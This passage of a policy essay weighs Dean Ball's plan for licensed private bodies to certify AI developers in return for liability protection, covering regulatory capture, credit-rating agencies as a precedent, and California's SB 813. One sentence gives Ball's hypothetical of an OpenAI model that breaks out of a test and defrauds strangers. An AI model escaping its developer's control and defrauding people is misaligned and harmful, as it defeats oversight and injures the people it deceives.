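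Ball argues that government would do the job worse. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he thinks regulators will need AI to oversee AI. Legislatures also underfund agencies even when both parties support their work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips with too little money and outdated computer systems. He also expects developers to share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

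He is more cautious about hiring, which he doesn't count among the problems unique to government. He writes that fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may make hiring harder for government, but that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts found able staff. Private bodies could pay more, but they would recruit from the same small pool.

The usual objection to private overseers is that they would end up serving the companies they oversee. Ball concedes that many of the overseers' experts would come from the AI industry and might own shares in it. He suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the overseers' boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a similar concern about the EU, where companies help write the standards and codes they will follow, which could weaken the limits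 on AI agents.

Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent for Ball's plan. The US government officially recognized a few private firms, which competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. A bank that disliked one firm's rating could try another, much as a developer could choose the most lenient overseer under his plan.

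Ball answers that if the commission revoked a private body's license, every developer that body had certified would lose protection, so careful developers would avoid lax bodies. I doubt the threat would be credible. A commission that had licensed three bodies would hesitate to close one that certified half the industry, and the SEC already seems to treat the largest audit firms more gently than smaller ones. The commission would also need its own specialists to recognize a negligent body. It might need fewer than a regulator that inspected every developer, but they would have to be just as good.

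Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, shares Ball's distrust of regulators but, unlike Ball, would rely on general law, because "Fraud is still fraud." He argues that agencies can't gather enough information to write good rules for fast-moving technology, and that large technology companies would shape the rules anyway. Ball worries that relying on general law would leave the first safety standards to judges and juries who know little about AI. Under either approach, the state must still prove its case. Legislators who rely on general law don't have to predict how the technology will develop, but a court hearing a fraud claim still needs to know what happened in the developer's tests.

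The dispute affects only some public lawsuits. The protection Ball proposes would not cover claims under consumer-protection statutes, or harm done by a model that escapes from a developer's own systems. He gives the example of an OpenAI model that breaks out of a test and defrauds strangers, and says few people would dispute that the company should be liable. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack could therefore have gone ahead under his plan. But Florida might have lost its negligence claims over shootings in which the gunman had used ChatGPT, if OpenAI had been certified and had not been reckless or deceitful.

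California considered a version of the idea and rejected most of it. Under the April 2025 version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models, and certification would have brought immunity from civil claims over harm. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. A later version replaced the immunity with a state commission that would have set minimum and advanced safety standards, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported. The enacted law contains neither the immunity nor the commission, so developers have little legal reason to volunteer for an audit and the state has no new specialists to check one.
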